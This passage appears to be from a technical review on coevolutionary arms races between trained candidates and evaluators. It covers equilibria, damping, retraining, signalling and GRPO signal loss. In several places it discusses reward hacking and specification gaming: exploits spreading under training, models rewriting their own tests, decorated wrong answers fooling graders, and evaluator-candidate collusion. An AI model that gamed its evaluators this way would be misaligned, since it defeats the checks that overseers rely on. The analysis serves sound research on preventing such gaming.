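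Hill describes a cycle in which the attacker sends units down both sides of the board ("flanking") until the defenders learn to spread out, then switches to sending one unit behind another ("tandem") until they learn to concentrate. His own figures fit this poorly. After training, flanking occurred in 94.0% of games and tandem in 98.2%, so the attacker used both in at least 92% of games rather than dropping one for the other. The tactics may have alternated earlier in training, but he gives their frequencies only for the end.

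He also argues that the cycle keeps the defenders from forgetting old skills, since the attacker would exploit the loss of any skill. But a cycle in which old tactics work again is better evidence that they forget than that they remember, because going back to an old tactic would gain the attacker nothing if the defenders had kept every skill.

To show that both sides need to adapt, Hill trained each side against an opponent that acted at random:

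| Attacker | Defenders | Average survival, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 19 |
| Random | Trained against it | 216 |
| Trained against random defenders | Random | 14 |
| Trained together with the defenders | Trained together with the attacker | 83 |

Defenders trained against the random attacker lasted 216 steps, while random defenders lasted 19 against the same opponent, so the trained defenders had certainly learned something. But they rarely used the tactics that Hill looked for, and the attacker trained against random defenders rarely used them either.

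Hill concludes that one side stops developing once the other stops adapting, but neither opponent in this experiment ever adapted. The experiment shows that few of these tactics emerge against a weak opponent, but not whether the opponent has to keep changing or only has to be good. To find out, he would have had to freeze a trained attacker and let new defenders learn against it, then do the same with a varied set of frozen attackers. Hillis's experiment with sorting networks left a similar question open.

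The tactic counts can also be misleading. The attacker used flanking and tandem about 25 times as often per game when it trained with learning defenders as when it trained with random ones. But those games were six times as long, so it used the tactics only a little more than four times as often per step. The attacker's energy limit may explain part of the remaining difference, because it rises slowly during a game and so allows more units in long games. Game length doesn't inflate the defenders' counts in the same way, because their games against the random attacker were the longer ones, but their tactics are easy to score by accident. For example, four defenders who stand in different lanes for five steps count as spreading out, whatever the attacker is doing.

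Hill could have settled the main question without further training by testing the defenders from each of his 100 separately trained pairs against the attackers from the other 99. If he had also saved the defenders from halfway through each run, he could have tested them and the final defenders against the same unfamiliar attackers. Longer survival by the final defenders would have indicated progress, however much the curve had gone up and down in between.

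## Conditions under which the race settles

Settling can mean that the latest strategies converge, that only their long-run averages converge, or that populations that reach an equilibrium stay there. A race can settle in one sense without settling in the others.

### Averages that converge while play does not

The two-exploit loop settles only on average. Over a full cycle, the share of candidates using exploit 1 and the share of evaluators guarding against it both average one half, the equilibrium value, but neither stays there. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) gives the classical theorem behind this. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponents and what the player earned. If regret per round shrinks to zero for both players in a two-player zero-sum game, their averaged strategies approach an equilibrium. Follow-the-regularized-leader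 methods can keep regret that low, so the averages can converge even while the strategies themselves cycle forever.

In other games, average play is guaranteed only to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of behaviour from which neither side would gain by switching permanently to one fixed strategy (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020, *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*). In some games, such a pattern can consist entirely of strategies that do worse than an available alternative, whatever the opponent does.

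Averages also matter only if somebody uses them. A designer could save every evaluator from a run and pick one at random to judge each piece of work, which in the two-exploit loop would guard against each exploit half the time. But a company usually releases the last candidate rather than an average. In the inspection game's cycle, that candidate could use exploits in 30% of its work or in 1.4%, depending on when training stopped.

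### Keeping a strict equilibrium

*Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) works out when a coevolutionary algorithm keeps an equilibrium its populations have already reached. It concentrates on strict equilibria, in which either side would do worse by changing alone. In an ordinary equilibrium, a side that changes alone may do just as well.

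The inspection game has no strict equilibrium, but a designer could create one by planting exploits. Suppose 15% of the work the evaluator sees is known exploits that it can't tell apart from the candidate's own work. If each check lowers the evaluator's payoff by 0.1 and each catch raises it by 1, checking everything yields an average of 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 per piece of work even when the candidate is honest, while checking nothing yields 0. When the evaluator checks everything, the candidate gets 0.6 from honest work and 0 from an exploit. Each side would do worse by changing strategy alone, so honest work with constant checking is a strict equilibrium. The drawback is that the evaluator has to check all of the work instead of 40% of it.

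The algorithms that Benford and Lehre study keep two populations of equal size. They repeatedly select a pair of parents, one from each population, and mutate both to produce the next generation. Let γ be the share of all possible pairs, one individual from each side, that are at the equilibrium. If half of each population plays its equilibrium strategy, γ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The algorithm is γ-stable if populations that start with at least this share have only a tiny chance of falling to it or below it for a very long time. In symbols,

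P(the share falls to γ or below within e^(δλ) generations) ≤ e^(−δλ)

where λ is the population size and δ is a positive constant that does not depend on λ.

Whether this holds depends on how strongly the algorithm mutates its individuals. Let q be the probability that mutation leaves both members of a pair unchanged. If q is below γ, no method of selection is good enough, because even if selection picked equilibrium strategies every time, mutation would leave only about a fraction q of the next generation's pairs at the equilibrium. Benford and Lehre prove this for games in which strategies are strings of bits and mutation treats every position alike.

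Real selection makes mistakes, so it needs milder mutation. For the pairwise dominance algorithm, which Lehre and colleagues used on DefendIt, a single strict equilibrium is safe if

q > 1/(3√γ − 2γ)²

Benford and Lehre also analyse a tournament. In one version, the algorithm draws ten individuals from a population, tests them against ten random opponents and selects the one whose worst result is best. The table gives the share of pairs that mutation must leave unchanged for each guarantee to hold.

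| Share of pairs at the equilibrium | Pairwise dominance | Tournament of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | no guarantee | 31% |
| 25% | no guarantee | 28% |
| 36% | 86% | 37% |
| 56% | 79% | 56% |
| 81% | 86% | 81% |

The tournament tolerates far more mutation than pairwise dominance, although the comparison is slightly unfair. The tournament's guarantee covers only zero-sum games, and pairwise dominance has a somewhat better bound for those games than the one shown.

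The lowest figure for pairwise dominance is 64/81, or about 79%, so each individual must have at least an 8 in 9 chance of escaping mutation. A mutation rate that flips an average of one bit per string would leave only about 37% of individuals unchanged. If the equilibrium accounts for a quarter of the pairs or fewer, no mutation rate guarantees that the algorithm will keep it, and Benford and Lehre show that in some games the algorithm then loses it. The algorithm could therefore lose an equilibrium that a single pair has just discovered. Benford and Lehre call for algorithms that are guaranteed to keep an equilibrium found by a single pair.

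The experiments tested the bounds on three zero-sum games with known equilibria. Populations of 10,000 started with various shares of the equilibrium, and each setting was run 25 times. The observed boundary between keeping and losing the equilibrium fell between the proven bounds. However, each run used only 400,000 payoff evaluations, so a pairwise dominance run, at three evaluations per selected pair, lasted about 13 generations. That is long enough to see whether the equilibrium's share starts to fall, but much too short to test the exponentially long periods in the theorem.

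Mild mutation helps an algorithm keep an equilibrium but slows the search for one. *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (2025), also by Benford and Lehre, studies an operator that may ease this conflict. For a decision with two options, it randomises an individual's choice with probability 0.05p(1 − p), where p is the share of the population that chooses one of the options. The probability is 1.25% when the population is evenly split and approaches zero as the population converges on one option. In a game that requires correct answers to a long series of challenges, the operator cut the average number of plays needed to find a perfect strategy from about 106,000 to 55,000. Benford and Lehre also prove that an evolutionary algorithm that evaluates candidates only against random opponents needs exponential time on this game.

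### Why mixed equilibria are harder to hold

In a mixed equilibrium, each side is indifferent between the strategies it uses, so it has no incentive to reverse a small change in its own behavior. Suppose the exploit rate in the inspection game drifts from 10% to 12% while the evaluator checks 40% of the work. The candidate has no reason to go back to 10%, but the evaluator has a reason to check more. As it does, exploits become less common, and they fall below 10% before the checking rate comes down again.

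Flokas and colleagues prove that this problem affects every follow-the-regularized-leader method in continuous time. As the game proceeds, these methods' running payoff totals change in a way that preserves volume, so a set of starting points can change shape but can't shrink. Nearby starting points therefore can't all converge to a mixed equilibrium, because the set would have to shrink. A strict equilibrium avoids the problem because the best strategy's lead in total payoff can grow forever while the player's actual strategy hardly changes.

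Their result and earlier work together show that, outside some exceptional games, an equilibrium attracts all nearby play under these methods exactly when it is strict. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) proves that no schedule of step sizes makes a mixed equilibrium attracting in this sense when players learn in discrete steps from imperfect information.

A designer who wants an evaluator to check 40% of the work at random therefore can't rely on ordinary training to keep it at that rate. The designer can instead fix the rate by hand, as in a Stackelberg game, or change the training method.

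### Damping

The game with payoff xy shows how a small change of method can reverse the outcome. When both sides took gradient steps of 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium grew by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps. Now let each side first work out where an ordinary step would take both of them, and then respond to the opponent's position after that trial step:

trial x = x − 0.1y, trial y = y + 0.1x
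new x = x − 0.1(trial y) = 0.99x − 0.1y
new y = y + 0.1(trial x) = 0.99y + 0.1x

From (1, 0), the pair moves to (0.99, 0.1) instead of (1, 0.1). Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so after 100 steps the distance is 0.9901⁵⁰, or about 0.61, times its starting value. Responding to the opponent's next position adds a small pull towards the equilibrium that outweighs the outward drift.

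Looking ahead settles the race only if both sides do it. If only one does, the result is the same as when they take turns, and the pair stays on a loop within about 3% of its starting distance. An evaluator would look ahead by searching for the exploits the candidate will use after its next update and preparing for those instead of the ones in the last batch of work.

Regularisation damps the spiral in another way. Suppose each side pays a penalty that grows with the square of its own number, so that the candidate's update becomes

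new x = x − 0.1(y + 0.2x)

and the evaluator's gains a matching term. The squared distance is then multiplied by 0.98² + 0.1² = 0.9704 at each step.

| Update, with steps of 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| Both sides move at once | 1.64 |
| The sides take turns | about 1 |
| Both sides look one step ahead | 0.61 |
| Both sides move at once and pay the penalty | 0.22 |

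Larger steps require a stronger penalty to stop the spiral. With steps of 0.1, reducing the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.05 or less would make the penalty too weak.

So and Ma (2025) prove a much more general version of this in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*. In their model, each side smooths its response, favouring the better strategy without switching to it completely, and moves only part of the way towards that response in each round. For a class of mixed equilibria they call locally uniformly stable, play converges near the equilibrium with any amount of smoothing, if the steps are small enough. Gradually reducing the smoothing brings play to the equilibrium itself, with an error of order 1/√T after T rounds. Outside that class, play cannot reach some mixed equilibria, whatever the step size.

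Smoothing changes where the race settles, however. In the inspection game, suppose the candidate uses an exploit with probability

1 / (1 + e^((h − (1 − p))/0.1))

where p is the checking rate, and the evaluator smooths its own choice in the same way. With the usual payoffs, the two responses agree at a checking rate of about 59% and an exploit rate of 13.5%, rather than 40% and 10%. If both sides jump all the way to their responses in each round, their rates swing further and further from this point. If each moves a tenth of the way, they settle there. Smoothing therefore stops the cycle but leaves some gaming, and in this case slightly more than the cycle's average.

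The KL penalty in language model training is a regulariser of this kind, except that it pulls the candidate towards its starting model instead of towards an even mixture. If the starting model rarely uses exploits, the penalty could reduce gaming as well as oscillation.

### Learning speeds and delays

Researchers gained years of experience with these problems from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator produces images or other samples, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator's score depends on how real the discriminator rates its samples. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) recount in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* that this approach succeeded with images, audio and text from 2014 to 2020 but has since largely fallen out of favour.

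If the discriminator learns much faster than the generator, it rejects every sample with near certainty. The generator then learns almost nothing about which samples were better, and the two disengage. If the discriminator learns too slowly, the generator can spend a long time exploiting the discriminator's current flaws.

In 2017, Heusel and colleagues proposed separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator. They proved that, under further assumptions, training converges to a local equilibrium if the generator changes slowly enough for the discriminator to keep up. Speed alone is not enough in the game with payoff xy. If the evaluator has the penalty from the last example and fully adapts before each of the candidate's steps, it will choose y = x/0.2 = 5x. The candidate then moves to x − 0.1 × 5x = 0.5x, so it halves its distance from the equilibrium at every step, even with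 no penalty of its own. Without the evaluator's penalty, the evaluator would have no moderate best response and would push y as far as it could. This is consistent with the two-exploit loop, where making the evaluator faster did not stop the cycle.

Whether the race settles can also depend on how long the evaluator takes to respond. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics on a deformable landscape*, Ebner, Watson and Alexander simulated 20 species that climb towards higher fitness on a shared landscape. Each species lowers the fitness around its own position after a delay, much as an evaluator might penalise what candidates were doing some time ago. In the main version of the model, the species spread out and almost stopped moving when there was no delay. With a delay of 2 time steps, neighbouring species could fall into cycles. With a delay of 50, the species bunched together and ran across the landscape,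 with the area of lowered fitness following them.

Ebner and colleagues call this last pattern an arms race and treat the stationary state as a failure to explore. A designer who wants gaming to stop might prefer the stationary state. On their flat landscape, every position is equally good until some species occupies it, so the species that keep moving do not improve, just as candidates do not improve by alternating between two worthless exploits.

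### Retraining on data that the evaluator has changed

Many evaluators are periodically retrained on recent agent behaviour, which the previous version has already influenced. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied when this retraining converges.

Suppose an evaluator passes work that scores above a bar b, and honest work scores 1 on average. Candidates respond to the bar by inflating their scores by εb. At each retraining, the evaluator sets the new bar at the average score it now sees:

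b′ = 1 + εb

Starting from a bar of 1, the outcome depends on how strongly candidates respond.

| Retrainings | Bar with ε = 0.5 | Bar with ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 32.15 |

With ε = 0.5, each retraining halves the gap between the bar and 2, so the bar settles at 2. With ε = 1.2, each retraining raises the bar by more than the last, so the bar rises without limit.

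Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the evaluator's training loss curves around its minimum and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. (This γ is unrelated to the one in Benford and Lehre's theorem.) If the bar minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1.

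A KL penalty can lower ε by limiting how far the candidate moves in response to a new evaluator. But the theorem also assumes that the response depends only on the current evaluator, which is false for a candidate that keeps exploits from earlier rounds. The response must also change gradually. In the unsmoothed inspection game, lowering the checking rate from 41% to 39% makes a candidate that responds fully switch from always being honest to always exploiting, so no useful value of ε exists near 40%.

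Even when retraining converges, the stable point may not be good. When the bar settles at 2, half of the average score is inflation. Candidates are doing no better work than at the start, and they have to inflate their scores to keep up with the average. Retraining stops changing the bar because the evaluator predicts the inflated scores correctly. An evaluator that anticipated the candidates' response, like Hardt and colleagues' Jury, would choose the optimal point instead. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the two points and show that they are close when candidates respond weakly.

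*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) describes another stable but bad outcome. Developers train a classifier once on a population, and each group in that population then grows or shrinks according to how accurate the classifier is for it. Suppose accuracy is 90% for a group that makes up 30% of users and 70% for everyone else. Average accuracy starts at 76% and rises to a stable 90%, but only because the other users leave.

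So and Ma find a related contrast between strict and mixed equilibria. In some strict equilibria, such as the one in the prisoner's dilemma, both players would do better if they changed strategies together. In the stable class of mixed equilibria that So and Ma identify, no joint change benefits both players, if we ignore payoffs that a player cannot influence. This result does not cover the designer, who is not a player, so a mixture of two exploits can be stable even when neither is worth anything to the designer.

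### When faking costs too much

Inflation can also stop because it no longer benefits those doing it. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in a 1973 model of education. Employers can't observe ability, but if study is harder for less able workers, there may be a level of schooling that only able workers find worthwhile. Schooling then reveals ability even if it teaches nothing. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that extravagant ornaments are reliable signals for a similar reason. In Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model, signals are honest at equilibrium because a given signal harms a low-quality animal more.

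Suppose acceptance is worth 2 to every candidate. A unit of inflation costs a good candidate 0.5 and a poor one 1. With a bar at 1 unit, both kinds find it worthwhile to inflate, and the bar doesn't separate them. As the evaluator raises the bar, poor candidates give up just above 2 units, while good ones would continue up to 4. More generally, a bar separates them if it lies between

2/(cost per unit for poor candidates) and 2/(cost per unit for good candidates)

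The evaluator has no reason to raise the bar much above 2, so the race settles there. Good candidates still spend about 1 each, half the value of acceptance, on a signal that may add no quality. If inflating the signal is equally hard for everyone, good and bad candidates give up at the same bar, so no bar separates them. The cutoff of 52 marks in strategic classification worked, even though each extra mark was equally hard for everyone to gain, because deserving people started closer to the cutoff.

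Exploits in training often carry no such penalty. Effort or computing time restrains a candidate only if it reduces the score. Ackermann and colleagues' models added brackets and HTML tags to wrong answers with almost no effort. A length penalty would lower the scores of these decorated answers, but it would also lower the scores of longer correct answers. The KL penalty applies to any departure from the starting model, including real improvement, so it helps separate gaming from honest work only if gaming requires a larger departure.

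Demanding evidence that the evaluator can check seems more promising. A candidate that has solved a problem can usually show consistent working with little extra effort, while one that hasn't must invent steps that will pass inspection. But training may make faking easier, as it did when Wu and Tang's models learned to rewrite their tests successfully. If practice lowers the effort a poor candidate needs in the example from 1 to 0.5, both kinds of candidate need the same effort and the race resumes.

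### A chord player and its discriminator

Wu, Brade and colleagues combined several of these methods in a real task. They trained a model to play chords alongside a live melody without seeing the upcoming notes. Separately trained reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody. The chord model learned to repeat a few simple chords, which were harmonious but dull, and musicians felt they had less control over the result.

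The researchers therefore trained a discriminator alongside the policy. The discriminator took only the chords as input and estimated the probability D that they came from a collection of real songs. The policy received a reward of −log(1 − D) in addition to the harmony reward and fixed penalties for faults such as silence and invalid output.

For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator updated once every five policy updates. After that, it updated only when the extra reward it gave the policy, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeded 1.0. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator updated 40 times during the first 200 and 27 times afterwards.

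The rule prevents the discriminator from getting too far ahead by freezing it whenever the average reward is at or below 1.0. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to a D of about 0.63, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the policy's chords are real. If the discriminator confidently rejects everything, D and the reward are both near 0, and it stays frozen until the policy catches up. If it can't distinguish the policy's chords from real ones, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69, so it also stays frozen. The usual equilibrium of an adversarial network is therefore a resting point under this rule. However, a policy could also settle with a flaw that the discriminator has not learned to detect, as long as the average reward does not exceed 1.0.

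The table gives results on unseen melodies from the same datasets as the training songs. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is roughly the effective number of different chord patterns.

| System | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate songs | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
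| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Across three training runs, diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a difference several times the variation between runs. Harmony also increased, but that gain was much less certain. The results were similar on a separate collection of songs and with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

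Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems. They gave the system with the discriminator the highest average ratings. They also rated it significantly higher than ReaLchords, an earlier reinforcement learning system, for speed of adaptation and sense of control. But ReaLchords also had less varied training data and no bonus for randomness in its choices, so the ratings do not isolate the discriminator's effect.

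The experiment also does not show that the race would settle if training continued, because both networks' learning rates fell to a tenth of their peak by the end, which would slow changes in almost any contest. Giving the discriminator more influence by doubling the weight of its reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and slightly reduced diversity.

When Wu and colleagues removed the fixed penalties, the policy exploited the remaining rewards by producing sequences that were not valid chords, even though the discriminator was still training against it. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output stopped this.

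## Stable outcomes that leave quality low

A race between candidates and an evaluator can settle while the candidates are still bad at their task. Three different failures look equally calm from outside:

- In disengagement, selection has stopped because every candidate gets the same score. As O'Reilly and colleagues point out, the opponents can be either too hard or too easy.
- In a mediocre stable state, selection still works, but it punishes every small change, so both sides stop improving well below what they could reach.
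- In collusion, the evaluator and the candidate both do well out of behaviour that doesn't raise true quality. Neither has to intend this, because training only has to reward both for the same thing.

*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on coevolution, gives examples of disengagement and collusion from schools in England and Wales. Disengagement was beginning at A-level, the exam that universities use to choose between applicants. In 2003, 38.9% of mathematics students got an A, so the grade was becoming less useful for telling the best students apart. Collusion appeared in tests whose results could affect teachers' jobs. Eleven primary schools lost their results in 2001 because investigators couldn't be sure that the work was the pupils' own, and one head teacher admitted changing answers.

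| Outcome | Score curves | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | One side flat near its maximum, the other near its minimum | Spread of scores among candidates that face the same tests |
| Mediocre stable state | Both flat, often at a middling level | Contests against strong opponents from outside the run |
| Collusion | Both high or rising | Accuracy on work with known answers |

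The spread of scores doesn't distinguish failure from success, since perfect sorting networks also all get the same score. Cartlidge adds that the networks can get worse after succeeding, because once all tests equally fail to find flaws, the tests drift and may become easier. Flaws can then return to the networks without lowering their scores.

### Evaluators that win too often

An evaluator that earns points only for defeating candidates tends to disengage. Suppose most tests already defeat every candidate. Only the few tests that some candidates pass show which candidates are better, but these tests win less often than the rest, so they leave fewer copies and selection removes them first. Once they are gone, the candidates drift and usually get worse, because most random changes to a good solution damage it.

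Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, took a remedy from biology. The myxoma virus, which people released in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains then spread, because a virus that kills its host quickly has less time to reach another. Cartlidge and Bullock therefore reduced the "virulence" of the evaluator by rewarding it most for winning often but not always. In the version that Cartlidge gives, the evaluator's score is

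f = 2x/v − x²/v²

where x is its number of wins divided by the number that the best evaluator achieved in the same generation, and v is a constant between 0.5 and 1. The score peaks at 1 when x equals v.

| Wins, as a share of the best evaluator's | v = 1 | v = 0.75 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

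Suppose v is 0.75, each evaluator meets five candidates, and the best evaluator beats all five. It scores 0.89, which is lower than the score for beating four (0.996) or three (0.96). The target is relative to the best evaluator's win rate, so if the best evaluator beats only 40% of its opponents, the ideal is to beat 30%. If every evaluator beats every candidate, they all score 0.89 and the formula has no effect.

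Cartlidge first tested the rule on a version of Watson and Pollack's numbers game. Each player was a string of 100 digits, all zeros at the start, and the player with more ones won. There were 25 candidates and 25 evaluators, and each met five opponents. Cartlidge gave the evaluators an advantage by making 75% of their mutations produce a one, compared with 50% for the candidates.

In a typical run with v = 1, the two sides disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations, and the candidates fell back to about 50 ones, the level that mutation alone would produce. With v = 0.75 from the start, the sides stayed engaged throughout. When Cartlidge raised the evaluators' mutation bias to 90%, the populations with v = 1 disengaged within 50 generations and never re-engaged. Lowering v after that made no difference, as the formula implies. In 30 further runs that began in a disengaged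 state, the time until the two sides re-engaged didn't depend on v.

Reducing v also weakens the pressure on candidates. Cartlidge measured this by letting a single population play against itself, so that it couldn't disengage. After 600 generations, the average number of ones was 99.1 with v = 1, 94.8 with v = 0.75 and 75.1 with v = 0.5. A designer should therefore keep v as high as possible without causing disengagement, and the right value depends on the size of the evaluator's advantage. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) describes a method that adjusts v continuously as engagement changes, and reports better results than a fixed v on sorting networks and mazes.

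Sorting networks are a more realistic case, and Cartlidge's results on them help answer whether tests have to evolve or only have to keep changing, which Hillis left open. Cartlidge evolved networks of 45 comparisons for 13 inputs, with 30 runs per setting, and compared evolving tests with fresh random ones. In freely mixing populations, tests that evolved with v = 1, the aim Hillis gave his parasites, produced significantly better networks than random tests only once the population reached 100. Tests with v = 0.75 or 0.5 did significantly better than both, especially in small populations. On a grid like Hillis's, they were ahead at every population size from 25 to 225.

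Cartlidge's sorting results suggest that an evolving evaluator can lose its advantage when the population is small, though he doesn't consider them conclusive. They don't show that Hillis's tests were no better than random ones, because Hillis had 65,536 individuals and disengagement becomes less likely as populations grow.

The rule has a weakness that these experiments couldn't expose, since their contests had no noise. If some evaluator fails every candidate and v is 0.75, the ideal is to fail 75% of them. A judge that ignores the work and fails 75% of candidates at random will hit that target on average. Its scores will have a healthy-looking spread but contain no information about quality. A language model that grades inconsistently could come close to this. Giving the judge the same answer twice would reveal the problem.

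Another approach is to reward tests for being easy as long as they still defeat the candidate. Pagie and Mitchell did this in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, where the candidates were rules for updating a row of 149 cells. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1 and updates according to its neighbours. A good rule turns every cell to the digit that was in the majority at the start. Rows that are almost evenly split are the hardest. A test row scored nothing if the rule classified it correctly, and otherwise scored the distance between its share of ones and one half. High-quality rules evolved in 86 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 when the rows were random.

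Most of the runs with random rows got stuck on the shortcut of looking for a long block of one digit, which is a fair sign of the majority in a random row. Evolved rows contained misleading blocks, which pushed the candidates towards better rules. But the evolved rows also exploited quirks of those better rules, and Pagie and Mitchell found that the rules could become less general as a result. The comparison runs had no evolving tests, so they don't show how much the bonus for easy tests contributed.

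### When all the answers get the same score

Language model training can lose its signal in the same way. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares them with one another. An answer with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage is the selection rule's f − f̄ in different units. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula for the advantage divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero. The reward therefore doesn't make any answer in the group more or less likely.

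When each answer is simply right or wrong, this happens if all are right or all are wrong. If the model passes a prompt with probability p and its g answers are independent, the probability of that is

pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ

| Pass rate | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

More than half of all groups of eight give no signal once the pass rate is below about 8% or above about 92%. Using sixteen answers per group instead of eight reduces the share of such groups at a 95% pass rate from 66% to 44%, but the model has to write twice as many answers. The share in practice can be as large as in the table. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training.

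The average reward alone can hide this, because it may stay level for many reasons. *SCOPE-RL* defines a more direct measure, the share of prompts whose answers receive different rewards. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracks the share of problems on which every answer fails and finds a correlation of −0.86 between that share and relative performance. This doesn't establish that lost signal hurt performance, since a weaker model will have more problems on which every answer fails anyway.

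While a specification-gaming exploit is spreading, most groups contain both exploits and honest failures, so training reinforces the exploit. Once all eight answers in a group use it, they get the same reward, and training neither reinforces nor removes it. The exploit then stays at roughly its current level unless updates from other prompts change it.

Several remedies restore the training signal without checking whether the rewards are right. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, which detects groups with identical rewards and samples again. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group average with a fixed reference, so that every correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1. When all eight answers in a group fail, training then makes those answers less likely, which makes at least one success more likely next time. But when all eight pass, training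 reinforces them all. If they passed because of an exploit, this strengthens it, whereas ordinary GRPO would not have reinforced it.

Judges that give graded scores create a different problem. Suppose seven answers score 0.98 and one scores 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.38 for the seven and 2.65 for the one, the same as if one answer had passed and seven had failed. A difference that may be noise therefore moves the model as much as a real success would. The share of groups with varying rewards would be close to 100% here even if the variation were noise, so a designer also needs to compare the size of the variation with the judge's own inconsistency.

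### Mediocre stable states

A mediocre outcome can be stable even without any loss of signal. This happens when an undemanding arrangement gives both sides a tolerable score and whichever side leaves it first scores lower. Suppose candidates work either carefully or quickly, and the evaluator sets either hard or easy tests. Careful work passes both kinds of test, while quick work passes only easy ones. A candidate gets 4 points for passing a hard test and 2 for passing an easy one, minus 1 if it worked carefully. The evaluator gets 3 points for a hard test that the candidate passes, 2 for an easy one, and none for a test that the candidate fails. The candidate's score is listed first.

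| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Quick work | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides would prefer careful work and hard tests. But when all candidates work quickly and all tests are easy, a candidate that switches to careful work sees its payoff drop from 2 to 1, and an evaluator that switches to a hard test sees its payoff drop from 2 to 0. Careful work spreads only if more than a quarter of the tests are hard, and hard tests spread only if more than two thirds of the candidates are careful. If a race starts with half the candidates careful and a fifth of the tests hard, both shares therefore fall, and the race moves towards quick work and easy tests.

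That outcome is a strict equilibrium. Benford and Lehre's algorithms keep bad strict equilibria under the same conditions as good ones, so a method that is better at keeping a good result may also be more likely to stay stuck in a bad one.

Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack worked on the payoffs behind this problem in 1998. In the design that Cartlidge attributes to them, an evaluator faces two populations of candidates, one friendly and one hostile. It gains when friendly candidates find its tests easy and when hostile ones find them hard. With one point for each, the payoffs show why they combined the two aims:

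| Test | Point for friendly passes | Point for hostile failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone passes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone fails | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only friendly candidates pass | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only hostile candidates pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A purely cooperative evaluator can settle on trivial tests, and a purely competitive one on impossible tests. The combined payoff favours tests that the friendly candidates can pass and the hostile ones can't yet. Once the hostile candidates learn to pass, the evaluator has to find new tests. Cartlidge objects that the design requires a third population and assumes that a test can be cooperative and competitive at once. The evaluator and the friendly candidates could also collude by settling on an arbitrary signal that the hostile ones don't know. The evaluator would then earn both parts of the payoff for a test that measures nothing useful.

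Cartlidge built a game in which specialists can settle into a mediocre stable state. Each player is a string of 100 letters, each H or T. The evaluator tosses a coin that is more likely to land heads the more H's its string contains. The candidate wins if its string matches the evaluator's in at least 30 of the places that hold the letter tossed. A candidate made up mostly of H's therefore does well on heads and badly on tails, but the designer wants candidates that can handle either.

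Cartlidge varied v and also tried sharing the credit for wins. With shared credit, each opponent is worth one point, which everyone who beats it divides, so a candidate gains by beating opponents that few others can beat. The typical runs went as follows:

| | Ordinary credit | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | Candidates cycle between H and T | Half specialise in H, half in T |
| v = 0.5 | Candidates become generalists | Candidates specialise, then become generalists |

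Sharing credit is meant to preserve variety, and it stopped the cycling, but it also produced a stable outcome in which quality stayed low. The evaluators settled on an even mix of letters, and the candidates won about half their contests, so the two sides looked evenly matched. Each specialist still did badly whenever the toss went the other way. This weakness could not be seen in the population's average, but testing every candidate separately on heads and on tails would have revealed it. Reducing v ended this outcome because evaluators no longer gained by being as hard to match as possible. They became easier to match, and candidates no longer had to specialise to win.

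### Collusion

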